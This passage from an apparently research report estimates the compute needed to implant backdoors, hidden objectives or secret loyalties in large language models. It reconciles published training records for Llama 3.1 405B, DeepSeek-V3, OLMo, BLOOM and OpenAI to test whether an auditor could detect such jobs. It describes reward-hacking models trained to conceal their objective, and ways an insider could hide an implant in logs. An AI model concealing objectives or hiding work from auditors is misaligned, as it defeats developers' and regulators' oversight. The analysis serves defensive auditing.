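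The table gives the amount of training text, the compute it implies at 40% utilization, and the result. In the runs marked "with reasoning", a model wrote the normal answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | GPU-hours | Scaled to 405 billion parameters | Helpful answers removed it? | Pirate answers removed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
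| 70 billion, with reasoning | 136 million | 40 | 230 | mostly | yes |
| 70 billion, without | 181 million | 53 | 305 | no | yes |
| 8 billion, with reasoning | 127 million | 4 | 214 | no | mostly |
| 8 billion, without | 37 million | 1 | 62 | no | no |

The token counts cover only the model's side of the conversations, so the real compute was somewhat higher. Scaled to 405 billion parameters, the jobs range from less than half to a little over twice the size of the reference job. That is a lot of compute for such a simple behaviour. Lamerton and Roger needed only 896 examples to train a separate simple backdoor for comparison with the loyalty they implanted, while the larger models here were trained on about 470,000.

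Much of the extra training seems to go toward making the backdoor durable. The researchers saved checkpoints while training the backdoors in and tried to remove the behaviour from each. Backdoors that had received more training were generally harder to remove. But the most durable backdoor in the table came from the smallest dataset, and for one of the 70-billion-parameter models, whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). So an auditor can't assume that a durable implant required a large training run.

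The pirate training also did not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up and returned as the same clean-up continued.

An implant added after the last round of ordinary training doesn't need to survive further training, so it could take less compute. However, AI companies keep updating their models after release, so an attacker can't be sure which round is the last.

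### A hidden objective in several stages

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious implant, which Anthropic built for research. The researchers trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. They trained Haiku to exploit 47 of them and kept the other five back as a test.

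Training never rewarded Haiku for exploiting the five flaws in the test, yet the rate at which it exploited them rose from 17% to 45%, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit particular flaws. This isn't a secret loyalty, because there is no principal, but like a broad loyalty it involves an aim that the model applies in situations its training didn't cover.

The training had three stages. The first trained Haiku on 522,670 synthetic documents describing the invented flaws. The second used 74,177 sample conversations, and in about 55% of these an assistant exploited at least one of the flaws. After these two stages, Haiku still discussed the flaws, which it was meant to conceal, in 39% of its answers to prompts designed to expose it. The third stage, 100 steps of reinforcement learning, reduced that to 3%.

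Marks and colleagues don't give the model's size or the number of tokens, so a compute estimate needs some assumptions. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, so the table assumes 70 billion parameters. It also assumes 1,000 tokens for each document, conversation and answer, and 1,000 answers per reinforcement learning step. Reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter per token, two to generate the answer and six to learn from it.

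| Stage | Amount of data | GPU-hours, 70 billion parameters | GPU-hours, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 522,670 documents | 152 | 880 |
| Sample conversations | 74,177 conversations | 22 | 125 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 steps | 39 | 225 |
| Total | | 213 | about 1,230 |

The whole procedure would use about nine times as much compute as the reference job if it were run on a 405-billion-parameter model. The estimate for the last stage is the least certain. The total would be about 3,300 GPU-hours with ten times as many answers per step, or about 600 if all the texts were half as long.

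The kind of training matters as well as the amount. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the second and third stages with preference training, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone, and that model did much worse on the five flaws they had held back. Preference training takes more compute per prompt because the model has to process two answers, and the usual method also runs a frozen copy of the model over both for comparison. If the answers are equally long, that comes to about 16 operations per parameter for each token of answer length, against six for fine-tuning on a single answer. An objective that generalises may therefore take more compute than the number of examples suggests, though only by a factor of two or three.

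### Would a broad loyalty cost more?

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes loyalties by how often they activate, from a single password to every conversation, and by how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions. Lamerton and Roger's models are narrow on both dimensions. A model at the other extreme would look for opportunities to help its principal in everything it does and work out for itself how to use them. The agenda calls it an open question whether anyone could build such a model with current methods, and none appears to have been published by October 2026. The nearest attempt, in *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, widened the range of actions that the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's models takes in favour of the same kind of principal, but did not make the model loyal in general.

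Implanting a hidden loyalty probably takes a lot of compute, partly because the behaviour has to carry over to situations that weren't in the training data. A model that has learned to favour a government in political conversations won't necessarily favour it when writing software for a defence contractor. The model would also have to judge whether acting is worth the risk of discovery, and a chat dataset contains few examples of that. Training can also make the behaviour too broad. Researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code found that some became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. An attacker who wanted loyalty to one dictator could end up with a model that praises dictators generally, which people would notice. Avoiding that takes additional training examples of when *not* to act.

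The opposing view is that most of the learning happens before fine-tuning starts. A large model's pretraining data is full of information about who the principal is, what he wants, and how people with a hidden agenda behave. A single prompt telling the model to act for a particular political party would produce roughly the right behavior, so fine-tuning would only have to make the disposition permanent. There is some evidence that this can take little compute. Owain Evans's research group fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as the name of his dog, without including his name. The model took on his persona when a particular format appeared in the request.

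The Hitler experiment doesn't settle the matter, because playing a familiar character on cue is very different from patiently advancing someone's interests. Marks and colleagues' model is better evidence, and it gives the lower estimate some support. Over 70% of the compute in the estimate above went on documents about invented flaws, which Haiku couldn't have known about otherwise. A model wouldn't need that stage to learn about a famous principal. But when Haiku was tested on flaws it hadn't been trained to exploit, it exploited them less than half the time, even though a behaviour like putting chocolate in a recipe takes no strategy. The Llama replication generalised less well in another test, in which the researchers described a new flaw in a news article and checked whether the model exploited it. Haiku's preference for flaws attributed to reward models, over similar preferences attributed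 to someone else, grew by 11 percentage points during training. Llama's grew only slightly, and the error bars largely overlapped.

Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone, but might soon acquire them. If so, most of the compute behind a broad loyalty would go into making the model capable, which the developer does anyway in its declared runs. The fine-tuning that implants the loyalty could use little compute.

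### How large the implant would have to be

Even if a broad loyalty takes a lot of compute to implant, the job would need millions of conversations to reach 0.1% of a frontier run such as Llama 3.1 405B's. That model's training took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or about 26 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization. An implant that used 0.1% of that would take 26,000 GPU-hours, or about 190 reference jobs, and some 16 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each. An implant that used 1% would take 264,000 GPU-hours and 160 million conversations.

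The published cases are a long way below either figure, as the next table shows. All of them are scaled to 405 billion parameters.

| Implant | GPU-hours | Share of the frontier run | Growth needed to reach 0.1% | Growth needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | 0.7 | 0.000003% | 37,000 times | 370,000 times |
| Reference job | 140 | 0.0005% | 190 times | 1,900 times |
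| Largest sleeper-agent replication | 305 | 0.001% | 87 times | 870 times |
| Hidden objective in three stages | 1,230 | 0.005% | 21 times | 210 times |

Reinforcement learning on long tasks might close that gap, though fine-tuning on conversations is unlikely to. Suppose the model learned its loyalty by practicing tasks such as writing software or running experiments, and each attempt took 100,000 tokens. At eight operations per parameter per token, about 117,000 attempts would reach 0.1% of the frontier run and 1.2 million would reach 1%. The GPU-hours would probably rise faster than the FLOP, because chips generating text usually run at lower utilization than chips in training. Implanting a broad loyalty could therefore conceivably take 26,000 GPU-hours if it requires practice on that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

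Even then, an auditor might miss it in the annual accounts. With a 1% error, the smallest job she can reliably find is 3.3% of the total. She could not reliably find an implant of 1%, even if the balance covered only the frontier run. She would need an error of 0.3% to find it, and 0.03% to find one of 0.1%.

### The work before and after training

Writing the training data and testing the result also take compute. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training on it takes. If a 405-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic documents for the hidden objective, that would take about 290 GPU-hours at 40% utilization. At 10% utilization, which may be more realistic for text generation, it would take nearly 1,200 GPU-hours, more than training on the documents. The real figure would be higher because the model also has to read a prompt for each document.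 In Marks and colleagues' pipeline, every prompt included a description of the fictional world in which the flaws existed.

Whether the developer's records include this work depends on whose model does the writing. Marks and colleagues used only Anthropic's models. One version of Claude wrote the documents, Haiku itself wrote the sample conversations, and another Claude model filtered them, wrote the probing questions and scored the answers. Presumably all of that ran on processors that Anthropic owned or rented. An insider who wanted to leave less of a trail could have another company's model do most of the writing, and the GPU-hours would then be in that company's records. For a crude backdoor there may be nothing to record, because the text can be made without a model, as when Souly and colleagues made their gibberish by picking tokens at random.

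Testing is harder to move elsewhere because it requires the altered model. Unless the attacker copies the weights to outside hardware, the tests have to run on the developer's processors, but they don't take long. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each version of their model on 100 prompts for each of ten flaws, or 1,000 answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a 405-billion-parameter model would need about half a GPU-hour at 40% utilization, or a little over two hours at 10%. Their automated interrogation added 100 conversations of three turns each. A legitimate safety evaluation of the same size would leave an identical entry in the log.

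## Llama 3.1 405B: reconciling the records of one large run

Whether an auditor would notice 140 GPU-hours depends on how closely the rest of the compute accounts balance. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is still the best large run to test this on, because frontier developers have since trained on many more chips but published less about it. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among the companies with new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods and compute, and they cited two sections of Meta's paper as an example of what a developer should give a regulator. Those sections lack full information about the dataset and the training dates.

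### What Meta recorded

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta pretrained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100s at an MFU of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage. Meta lists the GPU-hours separately, in the model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three model sizes despite its title. The 405B model took 30.84 million GPU-hours, or about 78 days if all 16,384 chips worked throughout. The reference job would take the whole cluster 31 seconds.

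The model card defines its figure only as the total GPU time required to train the model, which could cover pretraining alone or also include the fine-tuning that followed. Meta fine-tuned the model in six rounds and reports 8,500 to 9,000 steps for its largest models. If each step used 128 examples of the average length, 846 tokens, one round would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or 12 reference jobs. This estimate excludes the compute used to generate 10 to 30 candidate answers per prompt, from which Meta picked the best.

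The card's entries for the smaller models raise the same doubt. By the simple formula, with 15 trillion tokens each, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 14% of its chips' peak speed and the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 25%. The figure for the largest model is 35%. The smaller models may have trained less efficiently, or their hours may include work that the formula omits. At 41% utilization, the smallest model would have needed about 490,000 of its 1.46 million GPU-hours. The remaining 970,000 would be enough for 6,900 reference jobs, though there is no reason to think anyone hid anything there.

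### The hardware estimate

The simple formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP for the largest model. For the hardware estimate, NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as 989 trillion operations per second. At 41% utilization, Meta's figure for pretraining on 16,384 chips, the recorded hours come to

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.41 ≈ 4.5×10^25 FLOP.

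The hardware estimate is 19% higher than the other estimate, a gap equal to the compute of about 36,000 reference jobs. The hardware estimate also depends on which of Meta's utilization figures the auditor uses. It is 4.2×10^25 FLOP at 38% utilization and 4.7×10^25 FLOP at 43%.

Most of the gap has an innocent explanation. The table converts the work into GPU-hours and subtracts it from the recorded total.

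| | GPU-hours | Reference jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded on the model card | 30.84 million | 220,000 |
| Simple formula, at 41% utilization | 25.97 million | 190,000 |
| Attention operations, which the simple formula omits | 1.84 million | 13,000 |
| Lower utilization while training on long texts | 0.18 million | 1,300 |
| Left over for restarts, repeated steps and other lost time | 2.85 million | 20,000 |

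The last row is 9.2% of the total. A loss of that size is consistent with Meta's report that more than 90% of the time went to useful training. This is a good result by the standards of most accounting, but each entry is uncertain by far more than 140 GPU-hours.

### Utilization

Meta's 41% is rounded. The same table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists a speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which is 40.4% of the peak. That speed is presumably rounded too, so the two figures are consistent. But replacing 41% with 40.4% adds about 360,000 GPU-hours to the second row of the reconciliation, enough for 2,500 reference jobs.

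Utilization also changed during the run. Meta lists 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% for training on long texts. Utilization was lower on 16,384 chips because Meta doubled the number of chips but kept the total batch size the same, so each group of chips had less work per step. If a quarter of the main stage's work ran at 43%, the estimate for that stage falls by 300,000 GPU-hours.

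Heat also slowed the chips, which adjusted their voltage and clock speed as it got hotter around noon, so throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. The whole cluster uses about 393,000 GPU-hours a day, so a 1% error in its average speed amounts to as many GPU-hours as 28 reference jobs. Even a one-day balance would be too coarse if the auditor estimated the work from a speed measured in the cool of the morning.

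### Attention

Attention is the step in which a language model compares each token with the ones before it. The cost grows with the length of the text, whereas the simple formula charges every token the same. The missing operations can be estimated from the model's dimensions. In each layer, the model compares a token with the earlier ones and then combines information from them. Each of these takes about two operations per earlier token for every number in the model's internal representation of a token. The number of these is the model's width. On average, half the text lies before any given token, and training triples the cost of a forward pass. So:

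extra operations per token ≈ 6 × layers × width × length of text

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For texts of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, the extra operations add about 4% to the simple formula's count. For texts of 131,072 tokens, they add 67%. The stage with longer texts used about 800 billion tokens, only 5% of the total, but it could account for nearly half of all the extra operations. Adding the extra operations for both text lengths to the simple formula's count gives 4.07×10^25 FLOP, very close to Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06×10^25.

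The detailed count still rests on assumptions. Meta lengthened the training sequences in six stages, from 8,192 tokens to 131,072, but it is unclear how many tokens it used at each length. If the average length was half the maximum, the count falls by about 6.5×10^23 FLOP, or 3,300 reference jobs. Meta also blocked comparisons between unrelated documents in the same sequence. Depending on the software, the chips either skipped those operations or carried them out and discarded the results.

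Sources also differ on which operations to count. NVIDIA's instructions for measuring the speed of its chips give 2.17×10^16 operations for one 8,192-token sequence, which is 9% above the simple formula instead of 4%. That figure is consistent with counting comparisons between every pair of tokens, including comparisons with later tokens that the model has to ignore. If Meta calculated its utilization this way, the lost time in the table falls from 2.85 million GPU-hours to about 0.8 million. Both figures are compatible with Meta's "higher than 90%". The choice of counting method alone changes the balance by about 15,000 reference jobs.

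### Restarts and repeated steps

In Meta's setup, a single broken chip could stop the whole run. The chips worked in step, each waiting for the others' results, so a failure often meant restarting everything from the last checkpoint. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35.

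That comes to one unexpected interruption for every 51,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses almost the same rate, one failure per 50,000 hours, to illustrate how often an H100 breaks down.

It is less clear how much time the interruptions took up. *Resilient AI*, a set of Meta slides by Rabinovitsj, defines effective training time as the share of time not lost to restarting jobs or to lost progress, which is work done since the last checkpoint that the chips have to redo. An auditor has to treat these two losses differently because chips do little while waiting for a restart but work at full speed when repeating a step, and the repeated tokens count only once in the training total. Meta published no breakdown of the two.

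It also did not publish an exact total. A loss of 10% over the 54 days would be 2.1 million GPU-hours, or an average of 17 minutes per interruption. Erben and colleagues cite a much lower estimate, based on an analysis by Epoch AI, that the failures reduced utilization by only about 1%. At that rate, the run would have lost less than two minutes per unexpected interruption, which seems too short for a restart on 16,384 chips. Meta and Google have both described delays of about ten minutes in large systems without special recovery software. Ten minutes for each of the 466 interruptions would be 6% of the time. The 1% may be a fair estimate for GPU failures alone, but an auditor who took it as the total loss could be wrong by more than a million GPU-hours.

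Published records can also contain mistakes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, but the correct share is 35.3%. It also says that Meta gradually reduced the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens of training. At 16 million tokens per step, that would be two and a half steps, too few for a gradual reduction. If the true number was 40 billion, this phase used as much compute as at least 490 reference jobs, instead of half of one. Neither error changes the total for the run or matters for the paper's main purpose, but an auditor looking for a job the size of the reference job would have to resolve both.

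### The other 8,192 chips

The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B had about 24,600 GPUs, and the run used at most 16,384 of them. Over 78 days, the remaining 8,192 provided about 15 million GPU-hours. The reference job is equivalent to about one minute of those 8,192 GPUs' time. The run's records don't show what they were doing. Some were probably spares and others probably ran different jobs, but they didn't train the smaller Llama models, which used clusters with another kind of network.

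Idle time in the main run would hide more compute. An hour with all 16,384 chips idle comes to 16,384 GPU-hours, more than the 14,000 used by the version with a full search for the best settings. The reference job would fit on 16 servers of eight H100s each, logged as under repair for a little over an hour, so nobody would need to stop the cluster. With several failures a day, such entries would look routine.

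Meta's ordinary research could hide such a job even more easily. To decide how large the model should be, Meta trained small models using between 6×10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each. The reference job, at 2×10^20 FLOP, falls well inside that range. Meta also tested small datasets by training a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40 billion more tokens. Each test took about ten times the compute of the reference job.

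### The precision an auditor would need

To detect a job reliably, the auditor's standard error must be at most about 30% of the job's size. The table applies this limit to the 30.84 million GPU-hours of Meta's run and to the three sizes of implant. The last column expresses the error as time on the whole cluster.

| Job | Largest acceptable standard error | Share of the run | Time on 16,384 chips |
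|---|---|---|---|
| Reference job, 140 GPU-hours | 43 GPU-hours | 0.00014% | 9 seconds |
| Ten times as large | 430 GPU-hours | 0.0014% | 1.6 minutes |
| A hundred times as large | 4,300 GPU-hours | 0.014% | 16 minutes |

For the reference job, the standard error has to be close to one part in a million, so the auditor would have to know the total downtime over 78 days to within about nine seconds. At the rate Meta reported, the run would have been interrupted around 680 times in that period. If her timing errors were random and independent, she could be off by about a third of a second on each interruption. If she made the same error every time, for instance because the log recorded each restart slightly late, that error could be no more than 14 milliseconds.

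Meta's published figures fall far short of this. If the auditor knows only that the lost time was between zero and 10%, with every value equally likely, the standard error from that alone is 2.9% of the run, or about 890,000 GPU-hours. The detection limit is then roughly 2.9 million GPU-hours, so she would probably not notice if someone added 20,000 reference jobs to the run's hours.

### What better logs would fix

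An auditor with Meta's internal logs could reconcile the figures far better than an outsider with two public documents. Training software can record exactly how many tokens it processes in each step and how long the texts are. From those counts, the auditor could calculate the simple formula's result and the number of attention operations, provided everyone agrees on what to count. Timestamps for every step would replace the rounded utilization figures, and step numbers would show which steps the chips repeated after a restart. A list of the chips assigned to each job would show how the other 8,192 chips were used.

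Meta's engineers already collected data of this kind. To find faults quickly, they recorded every exchange of data between the chips and how long it took. They kept these records in a ring buffer, a fixed-size store in which new entries overwrite the oldest. This is enough to work out why a job has just crashed, but an auditor who arrives at the end of the year would find most of the records gone. She would have to arrange beforehand for the developer to keep them.

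Better logs wouldn't explain every variation in speed. Suppose a group of chips spent an hour on the declared run, according to the logs, but got through 1% less work than usual. Hot weather may have slowed them, one slow chip may have held up the others, or the chips may have spent 36 seconds on something else. Meta found such slow chips hard to detect because they still work and the delay looks like slow communication. To tell these causes apart, the auditor would need to predict each chip's speed far more precisely than the 1% to 2% by which it varies in a day. Erben and colleagues add that drivers, software optimizations and the chips' instruction sets all affect the final number of operations, so both of their methods give only approximations. They also note that when several processes share a GPU, its utilization can't be measured separately for each one.

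These variations don't affect a balance in GPU-hours, because an hour counts the same however fast the GPUs run. But if the auditor checked the logged hours against the work done in them, the variations would introduce errors of one or two percent.

### Larger runs since 2024

Records from 2025 and 2026 give more detail about lost time, but the losses haven't become smaller. The fullest public figures come from Google, which trains on its own chips (TPUs). For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it used several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. When some chips failed, the system paused for tens of seconds and then continued without them at about 97% of its normal speed, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements. The chips spent 93.4% of the run's time computing. Google attributes about half of the remaining time to these adjustments and half to rare cases in which the adjustments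 didn't work.

*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives the run's "goodput", or rate of effective progress, as 93%, compared with 97% for Gemini 1.0, an earlier and smaller run. The 93% apparently includes steps that were repeated because engineers returned the run to an earlier point while debugging the model. These repeats made up about 4.5% of all steps, and excluding them lowers the productive share to about 89%, slightly below what Meta reported for Llama.

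In a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 4.5% of the steps would be about 1.3 million GPU-hours, or 9,000 reference jobs. Google also repeated 0.25% of the steps because it suspected silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without an error message. Only 6% of these repeats turned up a real fault. In a run of Llama's size, the repeats would have used as much compute as about 500 reference jobs. Even rounding 93.4% to one decimal place leaves an uncertainty of 110 reference jobs in either direction.

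Larger clusters can lose much more GPU time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper from Meta and several partners, reports that only 44% of the time on about 100,000 GPUs was effective with the usual method, in which one failure stops every chip. The paper's method divides the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so a failure takes only one group offline while the others continue. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the effective share to 80%. At that level, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs still loses 20,000 GPU-hours every hour, enough for 140 reference jobs.

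## DeepSeek, OLMo, BLOOM and OpenAI: compute spent outside the final run

An auditor could calculate roughly how much compute the final run of Llama 3.1 405B should have taken, because Meta published the number of parameters and tokens. Most of a developer's computing can't be checked this way. Before the final run, which produces the model the company releases, engineers try out ideas on smaller models, search for good settings, restart failed runs, generate training data and evaluate the results. They decide how much of this work to do, so even with more accurate meters, an auditor would have no formula for the total to expect.

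### What DeepSeek left out of its total

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts. Another 5,000 went to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower connections between chips. At the rental price DeepSeek assumes, $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.6 million, and the reference job would cost $280.

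The reference job would be 0.005% of DeepSeek's total and 2.8% of the post-training entry. The version 100 times as large would be 0.5% of the total but nearly three times the whole post-training entry, so it would have to appear under another entry. Tampering with V3 would take less compute than tampering with the 405-billion-parameter model in the reference job, because V3 activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and at that rate the job's 81 million tokens would take about 15 GPU-hours. If DeepSeek rounded the post-training entry to the nearest thousand GPU-hours, the rounding could hide more than 30 such jobs.

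The total also leaves out a much larger amount of compute. DeepSeek states that it counted only the official training and excluded earlier research and ablations (experiments that remove or change one ingredient to measure its effect). Erben and colleagues recommend a similar boundary for compute thresholds. But DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 GPUs, which provide about 18 million GPU-hours in a year. The official training would use the whole cluster for 57 days, leaving about 15 million GPU-hours that an auditor would also have to account for.

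### OLMo and BLOOM

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its models along with their data and code, has measured its development compute, which DeepSeek left out of its figures. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.65 million GPU-hours for a series of OLMo models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Development took 680,000 of these, or 41%, spread over 813 runs. Development accounted for 159 tonnes of carbon emissions and the final runs for 312, so development's share of emissions was about a third.

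A year later, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reported 8.34 million H100-hours for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Development accounted for 82% of that. The paper compares this with about 50% of total compute for the earlier models, but the earlier paper's 50% was relative to final training, not to the total, so the real increase was larger. An auditor who compares such shares between companies would need to check what each one is a share of.

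The table divides the Olmo 3 figures by stage. Mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully selected data, and in this table it includes the training on longer texts.

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Development (GPU-hours) | Development hours per final hour | Development in reference jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 2.2 | 19,900 |
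| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 39 | 17,300 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 21,000 | 278,000 | 13 | 2,000 |
| Preference training | 1,900 | 65,000 | 34 | 470 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 36,000 | 467,000 | 13 | 3,300 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 80,000 | 830,000 | 10 | 5,900 |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 4.6 | 48,900 |

The stages after pretraining take little compute to repeat. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, explains that the team ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings because there is less theory to guide post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. Evaluating checkpoints also took a larger share of compute in post-training than in earlier stages, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

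The line between final runs and development is partly a matter of convention. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the engineers ran one fine-tuning stage twice at different learning rates, using about 9,000 GPU-hours each time, then merged the results. Morrison and colleagues count both as final runs. If the engineers had kept only the better result, the other run, which used as much compute as 64 reference jobs, would presumably count as development.

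None of these figures includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The institute generated that data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips, using about 4.9 million GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues count each chip's two processors separately, so the total is 2.4 million if each chip is counted once. An auditor who examined only the cluster that trained the models would find no trace of this work.

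BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, built by BigScience, a year-long collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that ended in 2022. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, report that the final run took 1.08 million GPU-hours on A100s, the generation before the H100. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, the final run caused about 37% of the project's computing emissions, and intermediate runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest. If emissions were proportional to GPU-hours, the other work took about 1.8 million GPU-hours. Because the 37% is rounded to a whole number, that estimate could be off by about 40,000 GPU-hours either way. The A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the reference job would take about 440 GPU-hours on it, and 40,000 GPU-hours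 would be enough for about 90 such jobs.

The energy figure for BLOOM's final run can't be used to check its GPU-hours. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't track the chips' power draw for the whole run, so they multiplied the GPU-hours by the A100's rated power of 400 watts. The two figures would therefore agree even if the GPU-hours were wrong.

### OpenAI's research budget

Outsiders have to start from spending figures to estimate how the largest companies divide their compute. For OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI used press reports of documents the company had shared with investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years. On that assumption, OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, and its total for research and development compute was $5 billion. Epoch estimated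 that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released from about that time, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost 9.6% of that total (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

The uncertainties in this estimate are far larger than a small fine-tuning job. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total rises by $1 billion, which buys 500 million GPU-hours at $2 each, or 3.6 million reference jobs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's range is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million GPU-hours at the low ends and 396 million at the high ends. For updated versions of GPT-4o, Epoch's range is 1% to 100% of the compute used for GPT-4o itself. The investor documents also date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections, and Epoch has since noted that it is unclear what the separate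 training and research entries mean.

An auditor with OpenAI's invoices could see what the company paid and for how many hours, which would remove most of this uncertainty. But she still would not know whether $4.5 billion was the right amount to spend on experiments.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later provided better data on total spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their research compute costs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Z.ai's total covers computing services bought from other companies but not research on hardware it owns or leases.

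These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations may differ. Experiments waste more of the chips' time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17% of the operations instead of 9.6%.

The next table compares the reference job and a version 100 times as large with each total. For the three companies whose totals are in dollars, the comparison uses an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

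| Account | Total GPU-hours | Share of final runs | Reference job | 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2.9 million | 37% | 0.015% | 1.5% |
| OLMo, 2025 account | 1.65 million | 59% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, official training only | 2.8 million | 100% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Olmo 3, without data generation | 8.3 million | 18% | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| MiniMax | 70 million | 23% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
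| Z.ai | 108 million | 12% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 2.5 billion | 10% | 0.000006% | 0.0006% |

At a 1% error, even the larger version is below the detection limit of 3.3% in every account, including BLOOM's.

### Why past ratios don't predict the next total

An auditor cannot reliably replace the missing formula with a ratio of development to final training taken from earlier models. The OLMo accounts show how much that ratio can change at one institute in a year. The earlier models took 0.7 GPU-hours of development per GPU-hour of final training. That ratio predicts about 1 million GPU-hours of development for Olmo 3, but the institute used 6.85 million. The extra 5.8 million GPU-hours would be enough for more than 41,000 reference jobs, though there is no reason to suspect any of it. Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the extra training stages, each of which has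 its own settings and data choices to test.

Ratios from other developers vary too widely to settle how much compute DeepSeek spent on unreported research for V3. The estimate is 2 million GPU-hours if DeepSeek resembled OLMo, 13 million if it resembled Olmo 3, and 26 million if it resembled OpenAI. Compute use also depends on the type of model being built. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model has one version that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. From the same starting point, the reasoning version took 96,600 GPU-hours of final post-training and the other took 7,100. During reinforcement learning, the reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

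Electricity use doesn't reveal the mix of work either. In the accounts for Olmo 3's final runs, an hour of GPU time used between 0.27 and 1.4 kilowatt-hours, including servers and cooling, depending on the stage. The chips that update the model during reinforcement learning used the least, because they sit idle about three-quarters of the time while other chips generate answers. An auditor who knew the total energy but not the mix could misestimate the GPU-hours by a factor of up to five. Low utilization wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because some of the institute's most important runs had it.

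An implant doesn't have to push any team over its planned compute use, though the developer's own plans might be a better guide. A large company presumably gives each research team a share of the chips, and a team that used twice its share would need to explain why. But researchers usually have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on, so the cluster stays full with or without an implant. If an implant takes 140 GPU-hours, someone's ordinary experiment loses those hours and the total stays the same, just as it does when poisoned documents replace ordinary ones in a pretraining run.

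### One more fine-tuning job

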